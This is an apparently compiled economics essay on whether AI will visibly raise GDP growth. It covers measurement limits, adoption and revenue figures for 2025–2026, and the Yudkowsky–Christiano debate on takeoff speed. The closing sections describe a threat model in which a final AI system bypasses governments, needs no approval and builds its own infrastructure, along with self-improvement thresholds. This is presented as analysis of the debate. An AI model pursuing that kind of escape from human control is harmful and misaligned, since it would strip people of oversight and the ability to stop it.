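Hulten's rule can also be badly wrong about technologies that speed up research. The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of its GDP on research and development. If AI halved the cost of research, the rule would imply a one-off gain of about 1.75 per cent of GDP. That would be right if firms did the same research as before and saved the money. But if they did twice as much research, and this raised productivity growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, output after ten years would be 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be widening.

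Twice as much research might not produce twice as much progress, because researchers may already have found the easiest ideas and experiments take time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which the steps that AI can't improve limit the whole research process, just as care limits output in the example above. One exception it covers is a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

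### New products and free services

Hulten's rule starts from an activity's existing share of GDP, so it cannot value a new product. In 1836 Nathan Rothschild, then probably the richest man in the world, died of an infection that a cheap antibiotic could probably have cured. Antibiotics had no share of GDP at the time, so the rule would multiply any cost saving by zero. To value a new product properly, an economist would need to know what people would have paid for it before it existed, which ordinary price statistics don't record.

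Free services barely register in GDP because their market price is zero. If advertising pays for the service, the money counts as a cost to the advertiser and enters GDP only through the price of whatever the advertiser sells. When a family uses a free website instead of buying a $1,000 encyclopaedia, GDP loses the sale, even though the family has more information than before.

Suppose 250 million American adults use a free AI assistant and would each pay $20 a month if they had to. That would be worth $60 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. Statisticians would miss nearly all of it, but even if they counted it in full, GDP would rise by that amount only once, and the rise would be invisible when spread over several years of adoption. At $200 a month the value would be 2 per cent of GDP, which is large but still less than one year's ordinary growth. Leaving out free services could therefore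 hide a real improvement in people's lives, but it could not hide economic growth of 20 per cent a year.

The omission matters less when people use a free service at work. If a free assistant lets an accountant handle twice as many clients, the extra fees count towards GDP, whereas the value of its help in planning the accountant's holiday does not.

### How long a change in growth takes to stand out

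Growth varies from year to year even when no new technology is involved. If annual growth has a standard deviation of σ points (a different σ from the one in the weak-links formula), the average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. A common test is whether growth has risen by at least two standard errors. A lasting rise of d points meets that test after about

n = (2σ/d)² years.

If σ is 1.5, a rise of one point takes nine years to stand out and a rise of three points takes one.

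According to official figures, American real GDP grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between 1995 and 2024. The standard deviation was about 1.8 percentage points, or 1.5 without the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. The 2.5 per cent average is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 years of data, so the last column of the table uses a standard error of σ√(1/n + 1/30).

| Lasting rise in growth | σ = 1.5 (without 2020–21) | σ = 1.8 (all years) | σ = 1.8, old average uncertain |
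|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 years | 52 years | never |
| 1 point | 9 years | 13 years | 23 years |
| 3 points | 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |

With 30 years of earlier data, the old average is so uncertain that this test could never establish a rise of half a point, no matter how much new data is added.

These periods are also optimistic, because at the end of each one, random variation would still leave measured growth below the threshold about half the time. With σ at 1.5, an observer would need 20 years to have about a five in six chance of detecting a one-point rise, even if the old average were known exactly.

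The effects in the earlier examples would be hard to detect. A saving worth 14 per cent of GDP, adopted over 15 years, adds a full point to growth only at the peak of adoption. Its average effect over those years is 0.73 points, which would take 17 years to detect, and the fast part of adoption would be over by then. If the technology spread in three years and saved 2.7 per cent of GDP, the average effect would again be 0.73 points, but it would last only three years. The standard error over three years is almost 0.9 points, so a technology of great commercial importance could come into general use without any detectable change in GDP growth. The original saving of 0.6 per cent adds only 0.044 points to growth at its peak, and that effect would have to continue for more than 4,000 years to be detected.

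Recessions cause false alarms, because output often grows unusually fast afterwards. American GDP grew by about 6.2 per cent in 2021, which is 3.7 percentage points above average, so a test based on a single year's growth would have wrongly detected a break from the trend. But GDP had fallen by about 2.1 per cent in 2020, and average growth over the two years was only 2 per cent. Recoveries can also last much longer. Output grew by roughly 9 to 13 per cent a year from 1934 to 1936, but by 1936 it had only returned to about its 1929 level. Comparing output with its previous peak avoids most of this problem.

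Booms are harder to rule out, because they can raise growth by a statistically significant amount without lasting. American GDP growth averaged 4.3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2000. That is 1.8 points above the average for 1995–2024, while two standard errors over five years are 1.6 points, so the late 1990s would have passed the test. Computers had raised productivity growth, and many people at the time believed in a "new economy", but GDP growth averaged 2.5 per cent a year from 2001 to 2007.

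Early GDP figures can also be far off. The first official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed American output falling at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent, and later revisions put the fall at more than 8 per cent. Revisions to whole years are usually smaller. If they have a standard deviation of half a point and are unrelated to growth, they raise σ from 1.8 to about 1.87 and the time needed to detect a one-point rise in growth from 13 years to 14. Revisions matter more to anyone drawing conclusions from the latest two quarters.

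Economists can often estimate a technology's contribution to growth before it is visible in GDP. Oliner and Sichel used separate data on computer prices, investment in computers and the output of computer makers, so they did not have to wait for a statistically detectable change in GDP growth. Crafts estimated in the same way that early steam engines contributed 0.01 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in British GDP growth. The method requires knowing in advance which technology to look for, and it misses whatever the price and investment data leave out.

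At the other extreme, growth of 20 per cent a year would be almost ten standard deviations above the American average, too far for any plausible revision to the data to obscure it for long. A single quarter at that rate would still not be enough evidence of faster growth. American output grew at an annual rate of about 35 per cent in the third quarter of 2020, but it was still lower than before the pandemic.

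## How fast AI is spreading, and whether it shortens the lag

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, has reached ordinary users faster than personal computers or the internet did. But people still use it for only a small part of their working time, and few firms have seen an effect on profits or productivity.

In the table below, the numbers of ChatGPT users come from OpenAI, as collected in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The share of American adults comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). The share of firms comes from a US Census Bureau survey, charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The last three rows come from a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, summarised in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

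| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT, world | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (autumn 2026) |
| US adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | about 45% (2024) | 54.6% (2025) |
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
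| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of US work hours saved by it, as workers report | 1.6% | 2.2% |

### People

More than half of American adults under 65 now use generative AI, so it has already reached ubiquity if the threshold is one half and any use counts. It passed that threshold less than three years after ChatGPT's release. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that only about a fifth of Americans were using a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one.

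ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly a fifth of everyone online. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* points out that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion. This comparison somewhat understates Facebook's reach, because a billion people were about 40 per cent of internet users in 2012 and only about 17 per cent in 2026. But when Facebook was as old as ChatGPT is now, only about 4 per cent of internet users had joined.

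ChatGPT's growth has become uneven. Its weekly users more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and rose by half in the next year. Much of the later increase came in a short period. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026 and gained about 100 million a month for two months. In December OpenAI still put the figure at more than 1.2 billion, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people were paying, about one user in twelve.

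### Firms

The share of American firms reporting AI use in Census Bureau data doubled within a few weeks at the end of 2025, mostly because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in any business function, which includes drafting emails. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) puts the share under the broader question at 20 per cent in early 2026, twice the share using AI for core production a few months before.

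The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In the next results, reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the safest comparison is between November 2025 and early October 2026, when the question stayed the same.

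Over those 11 months the share rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent. If it follows a logistic curve and every firm could eventually use AI, k is about 0.5 a year. Half of American firms would then be using AI by the end of 2028, and the share would take just under nine years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. A technology spreading at that speed must save about 8 per cent of GDP to add one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, by the formula in the previous section.

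The curve may be steeper than that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, so it must have risen by at least 4.6 points between May and early October, compared with at most 2.7 points in the previous six months. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects a much slower rise. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), it found that 20.3 per cent of firms in member countries used AI in 2025 and projects about 45 per cent by 2030. On a logistic curve, that implies 19 years to get from 10 to 90 per cent.

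Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption fairly well so far. Federal Reserve (2026) staff found that about 9 per cent of American firms at the start of 2025 planned to be using AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it by the end of June. Firms in a special Census supplement, analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, expected the share to reach 22 per cent by about the middle of 2026. It reached that level, possibly a few months late.

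Other sources give far higher figures. The highest, 86 per cent, comes from a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but it covered only people who had been through the bank's own training programme for small businesses. At the payments company Ramp, 56.8 per cent of customers pay for AI, but they are an unusually technical group. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms were using AI. The Census Bureau counts every employer equally, including the many with fewer than five staff. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 per cent.

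These percentages don't measure how much a firm does with AI. Among adopters in the Census supplement, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15 per cent of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

### Hours

Hours of use are a better measure of how deeply AI has been adopted. In a 40-hour week, the average American worker spends about two and a half hours on work assisted by generative AI and saves about 53 minutes. Those averages include workers who never use it. If users work ordinary hours, they spend about 6.4 hours a week on AI-assisted work and save 2.2 hours. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only an hour and a half a week.

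Most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. The share of workers using generative AI rose by 39 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the assisted share of the average user's week rose by only about 11 per cent, from 14.5 to 16 per cent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have had it. That is compatible with the survey, because new users keep joining and lower the average.

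The time workers reported saving per AI-assisted hour did not rise between 2024 and 2026, although the models improved greatly. Workers reported saving 1.6 hours for every 4.1 assisted hours in 2024 (39 per cent) and 2.2 for every 6.3 in 2026 (35 per cent). These self-reported savings are rough, and newer users may have less suitable work, or people may now attempt harder tasks with AI. Still, the ratio would probably have risen if better models quickly made the average user more productive.

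### Revenue

Revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay for AI, and it has grown much faster than the number of users. The best documented figures come from Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The first three rows of the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and the other two from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

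| Company and period | Revenue | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, which US rules require a prospectus to have audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | As above |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Half-year figures, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unaudited; an unnamed person familiar with figures shared with investors |

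Mediasat attributes the same OpenAI figure to the company's finance chief. Larger numbers in the press are often annualised, meaning that a recent month or quarter has been scaled up to a full year. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives two such figures for OpenAI at the end of September, $50 billion and $70 billion, so they are best treated as rough.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Growth then slowed from over 140 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third, which is still very fast. The $80.7 billion loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is a poor measure of the business's performance, since most of it reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.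 OpenAI's was $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, so its customers pay less than half of what the service costs.

The two companies' combined revenue was about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The sum is approximate because they count revenue differently. Even if every customer were American, that would be 0.36 per cent of American GDP. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, but their gain would have to be nearly three times what they pay to reach 1 per cent of GDP.

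A few firms do most of the spending. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. These firms, mainly in technology, finance and technical services, spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month. The median firm spends $16.32, less than the price of one ChatGPT subscription.

### From use to output

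Executives should be among the first to notice if AI is having a large effect inside firms, but nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. An acceleration of that size would take decades to become detectable in GDP, for the statistical reasons in the previous section.

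McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, covers a more recent period. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect from AI on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. This is disappointing for the companies, but AI can raise output without raising profit. If all the insurers in a market cut the cost of handling claims by a fifth and competition makes them pass the saving on in lower premiums, their customers gain and none of the insurers reports a higher profit. The effect could also have grown at firms that already reported one, which would leave the share unchanged.

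Software offers a more direct test, because researchers can count what programmers produce at each stage. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

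The gap is about what one would expect if coding is only part of the job. Suppose it takes up a share c of the work behind a release, and the rest takes as long as before. When coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when c is about 36 per cent. The result is therefore explained if the other 64 per cent of the work consists of deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. Measures of coding activity may also exaggerate the gain, since AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. The downloads suggest a further limit, which is that users have no more time to try new software than before.

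Wages and hours have changed even less. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They matched the answers to official records and compared how pay and hours had changed for users and non-users since ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. AI also created work, including for some people who did not use it, such as teachers who had to check whether pupils had written their own essays.

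A later version of the paper extends to two years after ChatGPT's release and rules out effects larger than 2 per cent. That is good evidence about chatbots up to 2024, but it doesn't cover the coding agents that produced most of Anthropic's revenue. Danish pay also adjusts slowly because unions and employers negotiate much of it in advance. A comparison of users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both.

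### What the national accounts show

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in US nonfarm business was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the quarterly rise as 3.6 per cent at an annual rate, but single quarters are unreliable. In the same release, the Bureau revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, a change as large as many estimates of AI's yearly effect.

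Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. But almost half of the newer period had passed before ChatGPT was released, and growth in the latest year was slightly below the average for that period. If productivity growth varies about as much as GDP growth, it would take 18 years to distinguish a rise of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth from chance.

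The worker survey gives a rough upper limit on how much AI-assisted workers could have added to productivity growth. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming show that the share of hours saved rose from 1.62 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16 per cent a year later. If workers had turned all the extra hours saved into output, productivity would have risen by about half a per cent, a quarter of the total growth in a typical recent year. That would exceed what Crafts estimated for steam in its best decades. The true figure is probably smaller, because people spend some of the saved time on breaks or on work that adds little. The estimate leaves out systems that run with no worker involved.

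Building data centres can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre. Of this, $6 billion goes on imported servers and $4 billion on American builders, electricians and cooling equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, even if the data centre is not yet running.

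The effect on growth lasts only as long as spending keeps rising. If the company spends another $10 billion the next year, GDP stays at its higher level but data centres add nothing to that year's growth. If it stops, GDP falls by the $4 billion. A construction boom could therefore push growth above trend and later below it, and neither change would be evidence of how useful AI is.

Estimates of how much AI investment adds to American growth depend heavily on whether imports are subtracted. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, did not subtract them when he calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of GDP but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners subtracted imports and estimated that AI investment added a net 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in the first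 three quarters of that year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, concluded that the contribution for all of 2025 was close to zero.

Economists also disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that it has. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and suggested that firms were starting to benefit from years of hidden investment, as his J-curve model predicts. Growth has since fallen to 2.1 per cent, which removes his most striking evidence but doesn't refute him. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said around February 2026 that AI was everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data, echoing Solow's remark about computers.

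Slok's reading fits the surveys of firms better. Most executives say AI has not yet affected productivity, which would be hard to explain if it had added a full point to national growth. An effect of a few tenths of a point is plausible and would be too small to see in the national totals.

### The case that better AI spreads faster

Most of the technologies in the earlier tables had to be manufactured and delivered one unit at a time, but AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT with a better one, hundreds of millions of people can use it the same day, so for them there is almost no lag between release and availability.

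AI prices are also falling quickly. Ramp found that the average price its customers paid for a million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) fell by 21 per cent in a single month. High prices slowed the spread of the car, but they are hardly an obstacle for AI.

The most important argument concerns integration. Today a firm usually has to connect AI to its records, rewrite procedures and train staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a sufficiently capable system would need none of this. It would be a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company as a new employee does, reads the internal documents, uses the existing software and asks colleagues when it gets stuck. Less capable systems would need so much tedious adaptation that firms might not bother with them, and adoption could then jump when the drop-in worker arrived.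 (Christiano expects those intermediate systems to be widely used, a disagreement that matters for the GDP argument in the next section.)

OpenAI's "dots" are a partial example. These personal agents work in a person's existing email and calendar, browse websites on a remote computer and sign in to accounts with the owner's permission. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and extended them to the $20-a-month plan worldwide in December. Millions of subscribers could then use them without any firm installing anything, but availability doesn't show how many do.

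Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence for rapid adoption. Coding agents improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, and the firms best able to use them increased their spending many times over within a year. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

### The case that people and institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate several processes that people often call "AI progress". Invention produces new methods and more capable models, and can be very fast. Application turns those models into products that work reliably in a particular setting. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy, and its speed depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. In their view, doubling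 the speed of invention need not speed up diffusion at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer reported good results, but when independent researchers tested the tool at a large hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Experiences like this make institutions cautious wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the prediction software in such areas still uses simple, decades-old statistical methods.

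They also questioned the claim that generative AI had spread at record speed. A chatbot costs nothing, while a personal computer in the 1980s cost thousands of dollars, and many people counted as users hardly use it. Their evidence was an early estimate by Bick, Blandin and Deming that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of American work hours. The latest figure, 6.3 per cent, is well above that range. That share is still small, but it has grown by more than half in under two years, which is quick for a process they expect to take decades.

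The strongest support for their view comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which links AI use to detailed job tasks. In 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and measures of what AI could do in each job explain only about half of the variation between workers. If one worker already uses a model for a task, the model is capable enough, so something else is stopping colleagues who do the same task without it.

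Price doesn't seem to be stopping them either. In the month when token prices fell by 21 per cent, spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65 per cent and the share paying for AI rose by one percentage point. Existing customers evidently used far more tokens, but cheaper AI brought in few new customers. A firm that spends $16 per employee per month would save little from a discount.

Liability gives firms a reason to keep people in charge of even capable systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. OpenAI's dots can make purchases, but the user must confirm every payment. Under that rule, an agent that could make a thousand purchases an hour can complete only as many as its user has time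 to approve.

Physical construction can also delay adoption. Wider use of AI needs more data centres and power, and new power plants often wait years for a grid connection. Some companies have found ways to avoid this wait. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first stage of a very large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, partly by putting gas turbines on the site. So the need for power may raise the cost of rapid adoption more than it delays it, at least until suppliers run out of turbines and chips.

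### Machine or new employee

Those who expect fast adoption argue that past technologies spread slowly because firms had to reorganise to use them, as when factories were rebuilt around electric motors. They think a firm could take on AI much as it hires an accountant, without reorganising. They also argue that young companies can start out with AI and take customers from those that won't change. Yotzov and colleagues did find higher AI use among younger firms.

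Sceptics reply that hiring is slow too. A manager takes on a few people at a time, checks their work for months, and can hold them responsible. Few managers would hand the whole finance department to recruits who are all prone to the same mistakes. New competitors also take a long time to win a market. Amazon sold its first book in 1995, and thirty years later online shopping made up only about 16 per cent of American retail sales.

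The dispute is mainly about whether advanced AI will be more like a machine or a new employee. Current systems are somewhere between the two, and some measurements should become more informative as the systems improve.

| Observation | If capability sets the pace | If people and institutions set it | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved per AI-assisted hour | Rises with each generation of models | Changes little | Down from 39% to 35% since 2024 |
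| Share of US firms using AI | Rises faster than a fixed logistic curve | Follows the curve or falls below it | Faster after May 2026, then unclear because of the new wording |
| Spending outside engineering | Catches up within a year or two | Stays small for many years | 28% of classified spending in October 2026 |
| Firms reporting an effect on profit | Rises soon after they scale agents | Lags by several years | Flat at 37% |
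| Work done without human approval | Expands as error rates fall | Waits for changes in law and insurance | Users must still confirm every payment by OpenAI's agents |

The third row shows a hint of change. Customer service and support rose from 0.8 per cent of classified spending in June 2026 to 13.3 per cent in October. If legal, financial and administrative departments follow at a similar speed, the institutional view will be hard to defend. If customer service levels off and no other department takes over the growth, coding will look like a special case in which the work was already digital, the results were easy to check, and the first customers were the people who build software.

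So far, the evidence supports a much shorter lag to first use, but only a modestly shorter lag to deep use. Neither finding transfers easily to physical products such as a household robot or a new battery, which can't be distributed through a software update.

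## The argument that GDP stays on trend until transformative AI arrives

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep growing at its ordinary pace until AI suddenly ends the world, in which case GDP figures would give no warning. In a September 2021 debate with Christiano, he described his main expectation as growth of 5 per cent a year, after which everyone drops dead in three seconds. Christiano put the actual growth rate at 3 to 4 per cent. Yudkowsky was responding to a 2018 essay by Christiano, who expects AI to speed up the economy for several years before anyone builds a system that could take over.

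Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still take the argument seriously, because most of it is about how long inventions take to become widely used.

### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky never numbered his premises, but his side of the 2021 discussions amounts to this:

1. AI prototypes are far ahead of the AI products on sale.
2. Regulation, institutions and reluctance account for most of that gap, so better technology does little to close it.
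3. The time between AI that could raise GDP if people adopted it and transformative AI is shorter than the gap.
4. The final system needs neither approval nor customers.

It follows that GDP stays on trend until the end, and that nobody ever sells the last prototypes.

Yudkowsky supported the claim about regulation mostly with examples. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly get people vaccinated sooner. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but immigration rules and hiring habits would still keep most people from working abroad. Governments that badly wanted to double GDP could open their borders and let people build more houses. Since they don't do this, he doubted that they would let AI build the houses.

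The vaccine example is weaker than it sounds, because most of the time between design and authorisation of the Covid-19 vaccines went on human trials, and not all of that was bureaucracy. But this makes little difference to the argument, because a cleverer designer can't remove a delay whether it is wasteful or sensible.

Yudkowsky did allow for exceptions. American prosecutors forced e-gold, an early online currency, out of business, but Bitcoin survived because there was no company to shut down. He concluded that a slightly better product gets blocked, and that only something clever enough to get round the rules will spread. He expects most AI to be like e-gold until one system is powerful enough to ignore governments.

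In a second discussion, with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky added that GDP is unusually hard to move because it is the sum of a huge number of activities. Many of them depend on one another, so a great improvement in one is soon limited by a shortage of something else. This is a less formal version of Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument. The final system escapes this limit by building its own factories and power supply, without buying much from people or selling anything to them.

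### The interval matters more than the lag

Suppose that at the start of 2030 a laboratory builds the first AI that would noticeably raise growth if widely used. Whether GDP rises above trend before transformative AI arrives depends on the interval I between that system and transformative AI, and on the lag A between that system and a real effect on growth.

| | Short interval | Long interval |
|---|---|---|
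| AI that could raise growth exists | 2030 | 2030 |
| Lag before growth changes (A) | 5 years | 3 years |
| Growth changes | 2035 | 2033 |
| Interval to transformative AI (I) | 2 years | 10 years |
| Transformative AI arrives | 2032 | 2040 |
| Years of faster growth beforehand | none | 7 |

GDP stays on trend until transformative AI if the interval (I) is shorter than the adoption lag (A). In this example, swapping the two lags would not change whether GDP stays on trend, because the two-year interval is shorter than both lags and the ten-year interval is longer than both. Even with the longer lag of five years, the ten-year interval leaves five years of faster growth. So if the interval is long, Yudkowsky could be right about every obstacle to adoption and still be wrong about GDP.

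A change in growth also has to be large enough to detect. By the calculation in the section on GDP, it would take about one year of American growth data to detect a lasting rise of three percentage points, and about nine years to detect a rise of one point. In the long-interval case, a three-point rise would be detectable about six years before transformative AI, but a one-point rise would not be detectable before transformative AI arrives.

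### Why they disagree about the interval

Yudkowsky thinks there may be a period of three months to two years in which "strange half-genius systems" exist but nobody lets them build houses. He also thinks there may be no such period.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that self-improvement can have a sharp threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron produces k neutrons in the next generation on average. If k is 0.999, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 in the same number of generations. Yudkowsky expects small changes to have similarly enormous effects when AI becomes good enough at improving AI. He also points to human evolution, since chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery but haven't built anything close to a tenth of our civilisation.

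Christiano replies that AI will take over AI research when it is about as fast as human researchers, not when it is already thousands of times faster. If human researchers double the usefulness of AI every year, AI-driven progress should start at about that pace and accelerate, with later doublings taking perhaps six months and then three. He also thinks that a system that could improve itself to overwhelming power within a month would appear years before any system that could do so within a day, and would therefore reach that power first.

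The chain reaction analogy doesn't settle this, because the change is sudden only if engineers raise k quickly, and going from 0.9 to 1 might take them an afternoon or ten years. The human example is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful enough to sell.

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than it sounded. Yudkowsky had said that going from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours or a couple of years, and Christiano believes it will take roughly a couple of years. Cotra suggested that much of their dispute was about how much effect the earlier systems would have. One person could say ten years and another two while describing the same future, if one starts counting at the first useful coding assistant and the other at an AI that does most of a scientist's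 work.

### What models say about the interval

The best-known estimate with a definite starting point is in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). It is for the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The abstract, published by Open Philanthropy, gives a median of three years.

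The calculation starts from effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation. To get there in three years, effective compute would have to grow about 21-fold every year. Growth is this fast in the model because companies invest more as AI becomes more valuable, and AI increasingly does the research on chips and algorithms.

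*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents a later version, gives a median of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for full automation, assuming it happens before 2100. The date is now mainly of historical interest because the model's inputs predate most of the spending and progress described in the previous section. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* says that Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation.

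Three or four years is short compared with most adoption lags. At the current pace, AI would take nearly nine years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of American firms. If Davidson's median is right and adoption stays that slow, most firms would not have finished adopting the first important systems by the time full automation arrived.

But the model does not itself predict that GDP will stay on trend. In the detailed *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform if adapting the work would be profitable and would take an organisation that made it a priority less than a year. He says his measures of economic impact leave out various possible delays. We therefore can't use them to tell whether those delays are longer than three years, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

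According to the report, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stayed as they are, because building a house would still require bricks and cranes. That is still a large rise, so physical bottlenecks of this strength would not by themselves keep GDP on trend.

GATE, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, simulates investment, automation and output together. In its standard scenario, growth rises far above trend while people still do much of the work. This supports Christiano's order of events, but investment in the model follows the choices a well-informed planner would make, so it leaves out much of the hesitation and obstruction that Yudkowsky expects.

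In the fastest simulations of the AI Futures Project's model, going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes only months, which would be too short for most firms to reorganise. But the model starts from automated coding, which comes later than the first AI that could raise GDP if widely used, so the full interval from that first AI to superintelligence would be longer.

### Whether a weaker system would earn money first

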